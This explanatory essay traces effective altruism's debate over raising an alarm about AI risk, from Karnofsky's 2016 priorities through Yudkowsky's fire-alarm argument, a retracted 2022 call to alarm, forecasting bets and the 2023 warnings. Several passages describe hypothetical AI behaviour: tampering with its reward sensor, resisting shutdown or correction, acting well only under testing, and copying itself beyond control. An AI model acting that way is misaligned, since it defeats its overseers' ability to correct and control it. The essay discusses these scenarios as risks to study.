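# Should effective altruists mobilise urgently around AI risk? The arguments for and against alarm

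## Before 2017: how AI risk became an effective altruist concern

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people who use evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good with their money and careers. Since at least 2022, its members have argued over whether to treat the risks of artificial intelligence as an emergency. Some want the movement to warn the public, spend faster and send its people into AI work immediately. Others think the danger is smaller or further off, or accept the danger but expect a general alarm to make things worse. Both camps use a way of reasoning that the movement had settled on by 2016, when one of its largest funders made AI a priority.

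### What effective altruists do

William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and one of the founders of effective altruism, describes it in *Effective Altruism* as a project and not a set of moral commitments, following the definition the movement's leaders use. The project rests on the claim that saving a life costs far more in some places than in others. According to *Effective altruism in depth*, the movement's own introduction, governments in rich countries will typically spend over $1 million to save a life, while insecticide-treated bednets in poor countries save a child for about $5,500. The bednet figure comes from GiveWell, which evaluates charities. If the gap is that wide, choosing where to help matters more than trying harder. Effective altruists divide their money and people among broad problems they call cause areas, which include global health, factory farming, pandemics and AI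 risk.

Several organisations have done much to shape the argument over AI. Giving What We Can, which started in Oxford in 2009, asks its members to pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. 80,000 Hours, named after the number of working hours in a career, has advised people since 2011 on which jobs do the most good. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *About CEA*, the centre also began in 2011, as an umbrella for the two, and its founders coined the term "effective altruism" in the process.

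Open Philanthropy makes the large grants. It grew out of a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). In November 2025 it changed its name to Coefficient Giving. By then, Coefficient Giving (2025) reported, it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give over $4 billion to causes from malaria vaccines to housing policy.

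### Ranking problems

To choose between cause areas, effective altruists look at scale (how much better the world would be if someone solved the problem), neglectedness (how few people and dollars already go into it) and tractability (how much of it more effort would solve). Open Philanthropy devised the test. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* turns it into three quantities that multiply:

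good done per extra dollar = (good done per % of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources per extra dollar)

The terms are defined so that the middle ones cancel. The last bracket measures neglectedness. A million dollars doubles the budget of a field that spends a million a year, but adds only 0.001% to the budget of one that spends $100 billion. There is also reason to expect less from the crowded field, because earlier entrants will have taken the best opportunities.

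80,000 Hours lists several weaknesses in the method. Defining a problem narrowly can make it look better. Malaria, for example, looks better than global health because it is an especially promising part of global health. Tractability is usually the hardest factor to score because it requires a forecast, while the others mostly require measurement. Scores for scale also depend on implicit value judgements. The 80,000 Hours rubric gives the same score to cutting the risk of extinction by 1% as to saving a billion years of healthy life every year, and the organisation calls such trade-offs "extremely uncertain".

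When success is uncertain, 80,000 Hours uses expected value, which weights each outcome by its probability. A 10% chance of solving a whole problem therefore counts the same as solving a tenth of it for certain. At $5,500 a life, a donor with $5.5 million can be fairly confident of saving about 1,000 people with bednets. Suppose the same money could instead reduce the chance of a catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people alive from 1% to 0.9999% (these probabilities are invented). That reduction of one in a million would save 8,000 lives in expectation, eight times as many as bednets, even though the money would almost certainly make no difference. The expected benefit is far larger if the donor also counts people not yet born.

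The usual objection is called Pascal's Mugging. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomical reward tomorrow. You think he is lying, but however small a chance you give him, he can name a reward so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value, and the same reasoning could justify nearly anything. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and went on to run Open Philanthropy, recalled hearing such an argument from supporters of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit devoted to AI risk. They told him that so much was at stake that donors should choose MIRI over every other charity even if it would almost certainly fail, he wrote in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016). He rejected that argument and later found that MIRI's own key staff did too. The term "Pascal's Mugging" came from MIRI, and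 its key staff expected to defend probabilities of at least 1% or 10% for the scenarios that worried them.

That is a good reply about the size of the danger. It is less helpful for the donor above, whose one in a million is a guess about the effect of the donation. If the figure is one in ten million, prevention saves 800 people in expectation, fewer than bednets would.

### Why AI might escape control

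The worry starts from how engineers train some AI systems. In reinforcement learning, a program receives a numerical reward and learns whatever behaviour raises it. DeepMind built one that took the score in Atari games as its reward and became very good at many of them. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Karnofsky considered how a far more capable learner, acting outside a video game, could tamper with the sensor that reports its reward, set the reading to the maximum, and then avoid being shut down or changed back for as long as possible. It would be maximising the reward its designers specified without doing what they intended. This scenario requires a machine with a goal that conflicts with human well-being and enough ability to pursue it. As Effective Altruism Concepts' *Existential risks from artificial intelligence* notes of such arguments in general,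 the machine does not have to be conscious or bear anyone ill will.

Testing might not reveal the fault. The system may find the trick only once it has wide access to the real world, so it would behave well in the laboratory and badly where the stakes are high. Developers who are racing one another may also not take the time to look. The philosopher Nick Bostrom added that a machine much cleverer than people could gain a decisive advantage over them, leaving nobody able to correct the mistake. Researchers try to prevent this through alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue what their developers or users intend. Many people in the field were unconvinced. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, compared working on the problem to working on overpopulation on Mars. Karnofsky objected that developers could build "tools" instead of "agents" that act by themselves. He came to trust this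 objection less as reinforcement learning advanced, because agents began to look easier to build than tools.

### How the idea entered the movement

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its first aim was to speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. According to Campos and Schiff's scholarly history of the field's donors and organisations, *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, MIRI turned to the dangers of AGI in 2005. Bostrom gave altruists a reason to care more about such dangers than about anything else. His essay "Astronomical Waste" sums up the utilitarian's whole duty in the maxim "Minimize existential risk!", where an existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

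People from this circle presented both ideas to Karnofsky in 2007, the year he and Elie Hassenfeld started GiveWell. He enjoyed the subject but was not convinced. No one with impressive credentials endorsed MIRI, so he assumed that the real experts had strong counterarguments they weren't bothering to state. He published his objections at length in 2012.

He changed his mind mostly because he discovered that the silence meant something else. He moved to San Francisco in 2013, met people who worked in machine learning, and got the impression that their colleagues had no real case against the risk but were uninterested or afraid of looking unserious. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. Karnofsky had skimmed it before publication, thought it close to what MIRI had been saying for years without much success, and expected researchers to ignore or pan it. But it was widely praised,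 and Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, agreed that there was a problem of aligning machines with human values. By early 2015 Karnofsky had concluded that no established field had the relevant expertise, so there was no expert verdict to defer to.

This finding only removed a reason for dismissing the argument; it did not show that the argument was right. Karnofsky listed among his reservations that he might be in an "echo chamber" of effective altruists and close advisers.

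Funding soon followed. In March 2015 Open Philanthropy named AI risk a priority within its work on global catastrophes (GiveWell, *Future of Life Institute grant*, 2015). Elon Musk was funding a $10 million research programme at the Future of Life Institute, a new nonprofit, and in August Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 (Good Ventures, *Future of Life Institute*). The next year Open Philanthropy (2016) committed $5,555,550 over five years to launch Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. It hoped that a well-funded centre at a major university would firmly establish safety research within computer science and attract more researchers.

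MIRI did less well. Open Philanthropy considered giving it $1.5 million a year and settled on $500,000 in all. The foundation's advisers had reviewed MIRI's recent papers and likened the total to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The grant was partly meant to thank MIRI for writing about value alignment in depth as early as 2001, when very few others gave it much attention. But the foundation complained that MIRI's undiplomatic manner had often made mainstream researchers more dismissive of the problem. Campos and Schiff think leadership passed in these years from MIRI's circle to people who thought AI easier to make safe and expected it to improve gradually. Open Philanthropy became the field's main grantmaker, with $330 million in grants by 2023.

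### A priority without an alarm

The case for concern already included estimates of how soon the danger might arrive. A person's timelines are the probabilities they assign to different arrival dates for AGI, or AI of similar consequence, and people call timelines "short" when they point to the next few years. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) preferred to forecast "transformative AI", meaning AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He gave it at least a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, but also thought it quite plausible that it was over a century away.

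Karnofsky acknowledged that the evidence was thin. In the survey he found most useful, leading AI researchers were asked by what year there would be a 10% chance that machines could do most human jobs as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034. Karnofsky suspected that most had answered off the cuff, and that enthusiasts were more likely to take part. He relied more on long conversations with three young researchers who were his friends. One of them, Dario Amodei, later co-founded the AI company Anthropic.

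Using those timelines, he applied the three-part test to AI. He judged its importance exceptional because of the stakes, although his rough impression was that a globally catastrophic accident was not highly likely overall, and he thought AI would do good on balance. He found it highly neglected, with only a few organisations working on it. Tractability had been his biggest reservation, because work on such a distant and poorly understood technology could easily be futile. He was persuaded partly by a list of technical problems that researchers could start on at once, and partly by the thought that building a field takes a long time anyway, which is also why he called a 20-year horizon "urgent" for a philanthropist.

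Karnofsky did not want public alarm. He believed that attempts to raise the profile of the risk had already contributed to inaccurate press coverage, which could lead to premature regulation and turn AI researchers against the whole subject. Others in the movement were readier to put AI ahead of everything else. *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016) addresses its case to anyone who cares about the quality of the future.

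### What "mobilise" can mean

In this debate, alarm is the claim that AI risk is an emergency that calls for an immediate change in what people say, fund or work on. Mobilisation is that change, and people use the word to mean four things: warning the public, as a 2022 post asked the movement's leaders to do; spending money faster, which leaves less for later years; changing careers; or dropping other causes, so that people and funds move from global health or animal welfare to AI.

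Someone can accept any one of these without accepting the rest. In 2016, Karnofsky wanted more people to take up AI safety as a career and gave much of his senior staff's time to the cause, but he opposed a publicity drive, expected that large grants might take a long time to come, and kept funding work on farm animals and pandemics. A donor could think the money should be given out immediately and still consider a public campaign a mistake. Such differences persist within the field. *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* (Olvera, 2026) describes AI safety workers who work on computer chips, cybersecurity and records of AI failures but do not think AI will more likely than not wipe out humanity.

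All four proposals raise two questions: whether the danger is large and near, and whether mobilising would reduce it. People often treat an answer to one as an answer to both. The donor's calculation uses a separate number for each, 1% for the first and one in a million for the second. Better forecasts, or a closer look at how AI systems behave, can raise or lower the 1%. They are little help in judging whether a newspaper campaign or a hurried grant would work, which depends on how governments, companies and researchers respond. Someone who fears AI a great deal may therefore oppose a public warning because they expect it to produce bad laws or alienate the engineers whose help is needed. Someone who puts the risk at only 1% may still favour a good deal of mobilisation if it costs little and is likely to work.

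## 2017 to 2022: the fire alarm argument and the post that was retracted

By 2016 a large funder had made AI risk a priority, but nobody had settled what would make it an emergency. Many AI researchers said AGI was too far off for anyone to do useful work on its dangers yet. In October 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, attacked this view in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. Effective altruists were still using his metaphor in April 2022, when one of them asked the movement's leaders to pull the fire alarm, then withdrew the request within days.

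### Why Yudkowsky expected no alarm

Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm gets people to leave by creating common knowledge, though most people would say it exists to tell you there is a fire. When it rings, each person knows there may be a fire and knows that the others know it too, so they can leave without looking foolish. He could not recall an alarm in his life that had turned out to mean a real fire, and smoke coming from under a door is better evidence. Yet people often stay put when they see smoke and walk out when the alarm rings.

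He relied on an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students sat in a waiting room filling in questionnaires while smoke came in through a vent in the wall. Some were alone. According to a Macmillan textbook, the others sat with either other unsuspecting students or the experimenters' confederates. According to *The Smoke-Filled Room*, a Weird Universe blog post that quotes the original paper, the confederates were told to look up at the smoke, shrug and carry on with their forms, and to say "I dunno" if anyone asked about it.

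Three quarters of the students who were alone reported the smoke. Only one of the ten who sat with confederates did, and the other nine coughed and rubbed their eyes for the full six minutes. The experiment also included eight groups of three unsuspecting students, and in five of those groups nobody reported the smoke. If each of the three had been as likely to report it as a student alone, the chance of a group making no report would have been 0.25³, or under 2%.

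Yudkowsky's diagnosis is pluralistic ignorance. Nobody wants to look panicky, so everyone acts calm and sees everyone else acting calm. He thought people were treating AGI the same way and that, unlike a fire alarm, no advance in AI would free them to show concern.

One reason is that even the people who build a technology may not realise it is close. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. People outside the leading project know even less. Researchers also judge how far off an advance is by how hard their work feels with current tools, which change quickly. Yudkowsky reckoned that one graduate student could do in a week roughly what the whole field could do with neural networks five years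 earlier.

He doubted that the confident long forecasts rested on any model of progress. At a conference where a panel of famous researchers had agreed that AGI was far away, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, they gave two tentative answers. One was a robot that could put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them, and the other was a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences with a pronoun that a reader needs common sense to interpret. A few months later the best score on the schemas jumped, but it stayed below 80%. He also cited a survey in which 352 researchers, taken together, gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 44 years. When asked instead about automating every occupation, they gave even odds within 121 years.

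Any sign short of AGI itself would also be open to dispute. When Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, people mostly learned that a machine could play chess without much general ability. Yudkowsky took AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, more seriously because its methods were fairly general, but anyone could reply that Go had turned out to be easy too. He asked readers who felt too uncertain to act on a 50% chance of AGI within some number of years to imagine that everyone on Earth gave the same 50% and agreed on what to do about it. If acting would then feel very different, uncertainty about the date was not what held them back. Once such agreement arrived, the problem would no longer be neglected, so anyone who had waited for it would be too late to add much. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) presented his conclusion as a choice: "You can either act despite that, or not act."

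This is an argument against waiting, and it applies equally whether AGI is near or far. Yudkowsky said he was not claiming that AGI was imminent. If the signs look the same fifty years before AGI as they do two years before, they give no reason to believe it is two years away. Someone who accepts the essay should start on alignment without expecting a signal, but how much else to give up for it still depends on probabilities that Yudkowsky thought nobody could supply. He asked only that people who meant to work on alignment "later" spend a couple of hours every six months on the best scheme they could devise, and publish it even if it was bad. He put no hope in public alarm. If a general panic came, he expected a Hollywood movie to set it off and the timing to be a coincidence.

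### Do people need an alarm?

Katja Grace (2021), of the research group AI Impacts, replied at length in *Beyond fire alarms*. She agreed with about half of Yudkowsky's essay. She thought fear of embarrassment probably slows people down, but doubted that they need an alarm to get over it, or that fire alarms work that way.

In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, a real alarm also rings, and the people sitting among actors stay where they are. In another film, people who hear an alarm wait until a person in a vest tells them what to do, then go readily. Grace guesses that alarms help mainly by waking people who are asleep, making an unbearable noise, and showing that some authority wants everybody out. They may also give a nervous person something to point to besides their own judgement. She thought that people worried about AI already had such things to point to, and that asking "have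 you seen GPT-3?" was easier than saying that AI seems scary.

She thinks people usually become concerned gradually. One person asks whether anyone else can smell something, another sniffs the air, and a third gets up to look. She thinks the history of other risks fits this pattern better than it fits the image of a siren. The US National Academy of Sciences backed the case against ozone-depleting chemicals in 1976, and national bans followed, but smaller groups had presumably been worried and investigating earlier. Concern over recombinant DNA also began with a few people and grew, despite opposition from other scientists, until biologists met at Asilomar to discuss it.

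If Yudkowsky is right, the evidence will look much the same until the end, so people have to act while still uncertain or not at all. If Grace is right, the evidence and the conversation will keep developing, and people can choose when to act as long as they correct for a bias towards nonchalance. In her view, someone whose best guess was to do nothing about AGI should not start acting merely because they learn that no alarm will ring.

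Grace also questioned how much the experiment proves. Three people who each doubt that some smoke is dangerous may have good reason to stay calm, and the smoke was harmless. Those who stayed told the experimenters they had taken it for steam, air-conditioning vapour or, in two cases, a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. They did not say they had been afraid of looking silly. Later research on bystanders is mixed. *Encouraging bystander helping behaviour in a violent incident* describes the inhibiting effect of a group as verified many times and cites a review of 105 studies. But *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* cites a meta-analysis that did not find the effect in violent or dangerous emergencies, where the presence of others can even make people more likely to step in. Security-camera footage from three countries showed somebody intervening in nine out of ten incidents.

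That research is about helping a victim, which is quite different from escaping a danger to oneself. If it applies to escape at all, it suggests that the presence of other people keeps someone from acting mainly while the danger is ambiguous. That doesn't settle the argument, because Yudkowsky expects the signs of AGI to stay ambiguous until it arrives.

One reader thought both writers could be right about the facts. Commenting on the copy of *Beyond fire alarms* at LessWrong, a forum where many people who worry about AI discuss it, the reader agreed that alarms are rare and saw this as the problem, because a mechanism for creating common knowledge costs money and nobody had paid for one. Grace had herself observed that fire alarms are something people have to build. She suggested writing cautious rules long before an emergency, when caution does not yet make anyone look frightened, and in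 2026 she made her own proposal, called Firebell.

### A call to vigilance

While Yudkowsky and Grace were arguing about when to act, Karnofsky was more troubled about what to do. In 2021 he finished a series of essays arguing that AI could make this the most important century in history. He gave transformative AI more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. His estimate for 2036 had barely changed since 2016.

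Karnofsky ended his series with *Call to Vigilance* rather than a call to action, because he thought too many questions remained open about which actions would help and which would do harm. He wrote that someone who spots a billion-dollar company should go for it, but someone who believes they are living in the most important century should sit down and think. He asked readers to take whatever steps seemed robustly good and otherwise to get into a better position to act later, for example by learning about AI, policy and national security, moving their careers in a relevant direction, and meeting other people with the same concern. They could also fill in a form describing their skills, so that he could find them when a need came up.

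Yudkowsky had warned about this kind of answer. In MIRI's early days he noticed that people who planned to donate "next year" were often still planning to donate next year when the year had passed, and he came to think of "later" as an addictive word. Vigilance could also become an excuse for delay, since Karnofsky named no date or event at which people should stop preparing and act. But Yudkowsky's argument only removes doubts about timing. Karnofsky doubted whether particular actions would help, and he could still doubt that even if everyone agreed that AGI was ten years away.

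### The post of April 2022

In early April 2022, Google announced PaLM, a large language model, and robotics researchers described new ways of using language models to direct robots. The same week, OpenAI presented DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from text. Days later, *It's time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022) appeared on LessWrong. The post cited PaLM and the robotics work as grounds for a better than 30% chance that the world had entered "crunch-time". On that view, faster chips and the companies' own priorities would make such systems extremely dangerous in three to seven years, between 2025 and 2029.

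The author thought researchers could soon combine these pieces into a system that makes long-term plans. Like the reward-seeking learner that Karnofsky had imagined in 2016, it would resist being shut down, because being switched off means failure for most goals. With internet access it could copy itself widely, and then nobody could switch it off. People have perfected every complex invention by trial and error, but they would get no second try with this one. The author promised $1,000 to anyone who could raise an objection that nobody had already refuted.

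The author proposed that effective altruists collectively turn to persuading AI researchers, starting with those whom the new papers had unsettled. The researchers would help bring about limits on the use of computing power. The author wanted the message to reach nearly all the major laboratories in the United States, Britain and China. A commenter objected that public opinion changes slowly and that decision-makers would be a better target. The author explained that "public advocacy" had meant advocacy among experts and amended the post.

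The author also asked who could pull the alarm for the movement, and suggested Karnofsky. Grace had described this kind of alarm, which works because an authority backs it. A commenter pointed out that Karnofsky had a conflict of interest. His wife, Daniela Amodei, was president of Anthropic, and by his own account the couple had equity in it.

On 10 April, within days of posting and under pressure from the comments, the author retracted the call, describing the post as "rash and ill-conceived" and without clear goals. Their change of mind was mostly about mobilisation. They stood by the probabilities for roughly human-level AGI, but no longer believed that raising an alarm would lead to the careful joint effort the situation required. They also conceded that AGI built in this way might not lead to explosive self-improvement, which had been the main reason for an alarm.

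### What the commenters objected to

One commenter, who spent time around EA's leaders, offered to argue for a strategy if somebody could show that it would work, but the post did not contain one. The commenter feared that if the community tried to turn itself into a fire alarm, "nothing real would happen, we'd spend our chips", and people might also lose their ability to think carefully.

Further down the thread, one participant proposed something closer to a plan: monitor the supply of chips so that nobody could assemble a data centre's worth of computing power unnoticed, educate experts on a large scale, and make dangerous AI as stigmatised as experiments on human beings. The proponent thought this would easily delay AGI by a decade. Critics replied that nine countries have nuclear weapons, even though those require scarce materials that inspectors can track. The counterargument was that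 an AGI nobody can control would also kill its builder, so no one who understood this would want to cheat. A critic responded that a country could still gain a great deal from systems just short of AGI, and that the plan did not explain how to tell the two apart.

A second objection concerned credibility. The author had written that crying wolf "isn't really a thing here", because AI's effects on society would be obvious within three years even if no disaster had occurred. Someone replied that "crying wolf is always a thing". Plenty of technologies affect society without posing anything like a 30% chance of extreme danger. The post named no event that could prove its author wrong, so the author could later claim to have been basically right. The author kept the probabilities but accepted this criticism and gave it as a reason for the retraction. A false alarm does damage credibility, but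 whether that risk is worth taking depends on how likely the danger is and how much a true alarm would achieve. People in the movement took up that calculation in 2023 and 2024.

Other commenters feared what would happen if the alarm succeeded. One thought governments would most likely rush out badly designed policies to show that they were doing everything they could. This commenter expected poorly aimed bans, a stigma on the field, and a shift of power from researchers to agencies over which effective altruists had no influence. The author conceded that this was a real risk and urged anyone planning their own campaign to coordinate with the others. Another commenter worried that listeners might believe AI could transform civilisation within ten years but miss that alignment was extremely hard, which would give them a reason to build AI faster. The author replied that the best AI researchers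 already knew how powerful AI could become and that everyone else would within a few years, so it made sense to spread the message about alignment.

An exchange in the thread illustrated the fear that careful thinking would suffer. When someone asked what made the new papers so important, the author said they did not have time to write it up. The questioner found this hard to believe, because if timelines were this short, the whole movement would have to change its strategy and everyone would need to see the evidence. The author then gave a hint but declined to go further, because a full account might give irresponsible readers a research plan. Such secrecy may be prudent, but it means other people would have to change their careers on trust.

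The post's forecast was less unusual than its tone suggested. A commenter found that users of Metaculus, a website that collects predictions, gave AGI about a 25% chance of arriving by April 2029. Their median date had moved from 2043 to 2039 in a week, although their dates for a stricter version of the question were about a decade later. Someone else gave the three-to-seven-year scenario a 10% chance or a little less, and concluded that EA organisations should keep most of their attention on longer timescales.

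A few people worried more about staying silent. One wrote that if effective altruists waited too long, members of the public would protest at AI companies first, and researchers would come to associate the subject with people they considered unreasonable. Another suggested a trade but doubted that anyone would keep to it. Those who thought AGI was far away would work on the urgent projects for three years, and if the world still existed after that, the others would work on the long-term projects for the next fifteen.

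### The bet

On 9 April, the day before the retraction, the researchers Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered to bet up to $1,000 against the post. They feared the post would lead EA's leaders to "try something hasty and ill-considered", as they explained in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* (2022). They would lose if two or more of the seven events they listed happened by the deadline. Barnett later went through the list and explained what he thought they had got wrong.

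| Event | Barnett's later view |
|---|---|
| AI scores over 80% on every task in MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects | Guessing already gets 25%, and the trend pointed above 90% within a few years |
| A laboratory trains one model with over 10^30 operations, or at a cost of $1 billion at cloud prices | If computing power kept doubling every six months, they would easily lose |
| AI scores over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems needed only routine steps |
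| AI solves over 80% of the competition-level programming problems in APPS with its first answer | Code could pass all the tests and still be wrong |
| AI wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | They may have relied on an exaggerated idea of how hard this is |
| A robot loads and unloads a dishwasher reliably, at close to human speed | Probably still a good bet |
| Tesla's self-driving system makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | The technology was already quite good, and 100,000 miles is not very far |

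The deadlines carried different odds. For 1 January 2026 the stakes were equal, so the bet was worth taking for anyone who thought two or more of the events had a better than 50% chance of happening in time. For 1 January 2030 the odds were three to one in favour of Barnett and Besiroglu. They put up $500 against $1,500, and the person on the other side needed to be over 75% confident to come out ahead on average:

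0.75 × $500 − 0.25 × $1,500 = 0

Tomás B. accepted the 2026 bet at $500 each, and Nathan Helm-Burger accepted the 2030 bet. The retracted post's author also volunteered for the 2026 bet, though they expected only the MMLU and APPS events to happen.

Several readers complained that the offer did not contradict the post. Its author had given dangerous AI a chance of just over 30%, which did not require 75% confidence in anything on the list. Barnett replied that the seven events fell well short of AGI, so a person who thought AGI might be close should find them likely. He also admitted that he expected to lose the 2030 bet, which he had accepted because the odds were good. Betting on catastrophe is also difficult because money is worth little to a winner who is dead or living through an upheaval. Even in a good outcome, Helm-Burger's side would earn 33% for tying up its money for almost eight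 years. One remedy is for the sceptic to pay at once and collect later if the world survives, as in an earlier bet between Yudkowsky and the economist Bryan Caplan.

Barnett became less confident over the summer. In June, Google's Minerva model scored over 50% on MATH, where the best published score had been 6.9%. Barnett had known the test mainly from the hard examples that people liked to quote, and when he downloaded the problems he decided that it was much easier than he had thought. Mostly for that reason, he cut his estimated chance of winning to about 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030, and by November he expected to lose.

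Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, although he did not think he had formally lost. GPT-4 averaged 86.4% on MMLU, but he doubted it had passed 80% in all 57 subjects, and he did not believe anyone had yet spent $1 billion on training a single model. He gave up early because he thought he would lose in the end and did not look forward to years of people declaring victory. Besiroglu conceded on 23 December 2023, two years before the first deadline. A reader who later returned to the list found that AI had met the test-score and mathematics criteria, but not the dishwasher and Tesla criteria. Dishwasher loading had hardly become easier to predict since one of the researchers on Yudkowsky's panel named nearly the same feat.

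The lost bet is good evidence that AI was improving faster than the post's critics expected, but weaker evidence that the post was right about the danger. A program can do well in examinations without being able to plan a takeover or resist being switched off, and Barnett thought there was a wide gap between passing tests and changing the economy. When a reader told him that he ought now to accept the three-to-seven-year forecast, he declined. He said his date for AI that scores very highly on college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025, and his date for AI that radically transforms human life from about 2070 to 2047, a large change for someone who had been on the sceptical side in April. Much of the time remaining until 2047 was an allowance for regulation, war and other delays. In *Updating my AI timelines*, from late 2022, he wrote that he would lean towards betting on transformative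 AI before 2039 if there were no such interruptions and his basic picture was right.

The bet has no bearing on whether an alarm would have worked. None of the seven events involved a government restricting computing power or a laboratory agreeing to slow down, and the commenters who predicted that an alarm would waste credibility and lead to hasty laws could have been right even if all seven had happened within a year. After OpenAI connected ChatGPT to the internet in 2023, one reader returned to the post and judged the alarm "entirely warranted" but the plan unhelpful. Three years after the post, another reader wrote that the author had been right, that the people who disagreed had lost their bets, and that the movement would plausibly have been better off if it had put its resources into warning people about AI. Somebody replied that the author had been right about the pace of AI, but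 asked what concrete action the author had told anyone to take.

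## 2023 and 2024: public warnings and the fear that they came too early

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a public chatbot, in November 2022 and the more capable GPT-4 the following March. The retracted post had called on effective altruists to warn AI researchers, and in spring 2023 many of those researchers began warning the public. Thousands of people signed an open letter against training larger models, and the heads of three leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside nuclear war. Some effective altruists thought this was the moment to drop everything and campaign. Others welcomed the attention but worried about what would happen to it if AGI took another twenty years.

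### Four appeals in ten weeks

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute and dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause should be public, verifiable by outsiders and joined by every key developer, and governments should impose it if the laboratories could not arrange it quickly. Developers and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules strict enough to make new systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for safety research. It did not propose stopping AI research in general, and it cited human cloning as a technology that society had already put on hold.

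The letter gathered 31,810 signatures, but no leading laboratory announced a pause. Yudkowsky thought its demands were too modest, so he did not sign it. A week later he wrote in *Time* magazine that governments should shut down the largest training runs indefinitely and be willing to bomb a data centre used to break the ban.

In early May Greg Colbourn, who had founded a hostel for effective altruists known as the EA Hotel, asked the movement to change course. He thought that GPT-4, once programmers connected it to planning software and other tools, might be only months from improving itself beyond anyone's control, and that AGI would kill everyone by default. He called for a global ban on training anything larger than GPT-4, backed by the UN Security Council, and for a public outcry from at least 100 million people. He said that newcomers to alignment research should switch to campaigning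 unless they were exceptionally gifted, that donors should consider selling a large share of their assets, as he was doing, and that people working on other causes should set them aside until a pause was in place. These requests covered all four kinds of mobilisation. He also advised campaigners to leave out caveats unless somebody asked, or to put them in footnotes. One reader objected that he had shown only that companies could afford a much larger model, and had assumed that such a model would run out of control.

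The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, asked for much less and attracted more famous signatories. Its one-sentence statement of 30 May said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", like pandemics and nuclear war. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the preamble said that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that the statement aimed to "open up discussion". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. No leader of Meta signed. The statement proposed no policy, so it committed the executives to nothing and was easy to sign for people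 who held opposite views on policy.

Three days later, Giving What We Can's *Rapid progress in AI* (2023) used the statement to ask for donations. It explained the alignment problem with the example of an AI that was told not to lose at Tetris and paused the game. It suggested that readers who could not work on AI risk themselves give to charities that did research, developed good practices, influenced policy or informed the public. It did not ask them to stop giving to other causes.

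### The case for caution

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who had worked on existential risk for years, wrote a note of caution that June. He feared that the campaign had succeeded too long before the danger, though he did not oppose it and thought early support from scientists and governments might well prove necessary.

Ó hÉigeartaigh thought AI capable of causing extinction was most likely more than ten years away, and perhaps more than twenty or thirty. But his colleagues outside the field were getting the impression from the news that it was close, and famous scientists, chief executives and politicians were staking their reputations on the warning. He asked readers to imagine 2028 in a world where AGI is still distant. People would have had five years of useful AI products, along with the biased decisions, lost jobs and misinformation that other critics had been predicting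 all along, but they would have seen nothing close to extinction. The panic of 2023 would look silly, and the politicians who had joined in would be embarrassed. Yet in this scenario the serious danger begins in 2028, so people seeking support for coordinated action would then have to persuade leaders who felt they had already been fooled.

Commenters had raised the same objection about crying wolf in 2022, but this version explains how the harm would happen. In this argument, the loss of trust matters because the danger is real and arrives late. Someone who thinks there is no danger has much less reason to care whether the public will listen next time.

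Ó hÉigeartaigh suggested telling the public plainly that nobody knew when such AI would arrive and that it could easily take more than a decade. Campaigners could still argue that the subject needed attention now because the AI might arrive sooner, present choices would have lasting effects, and the problems would take a long time to solve. He advised them not to gloat, since they might lose the public argument again within five years, and not to assume that most AI researchers agreed with them. He also wanted them to stop antagonising researchers who study bias, surveillance and other present harms. In 2028 those researchers might seem to have been right, and they already supported many of the same measures, such as outside testing of models, licensing and legal liability. He also thought someone should plan for the politicians' embarrassment before it happened.

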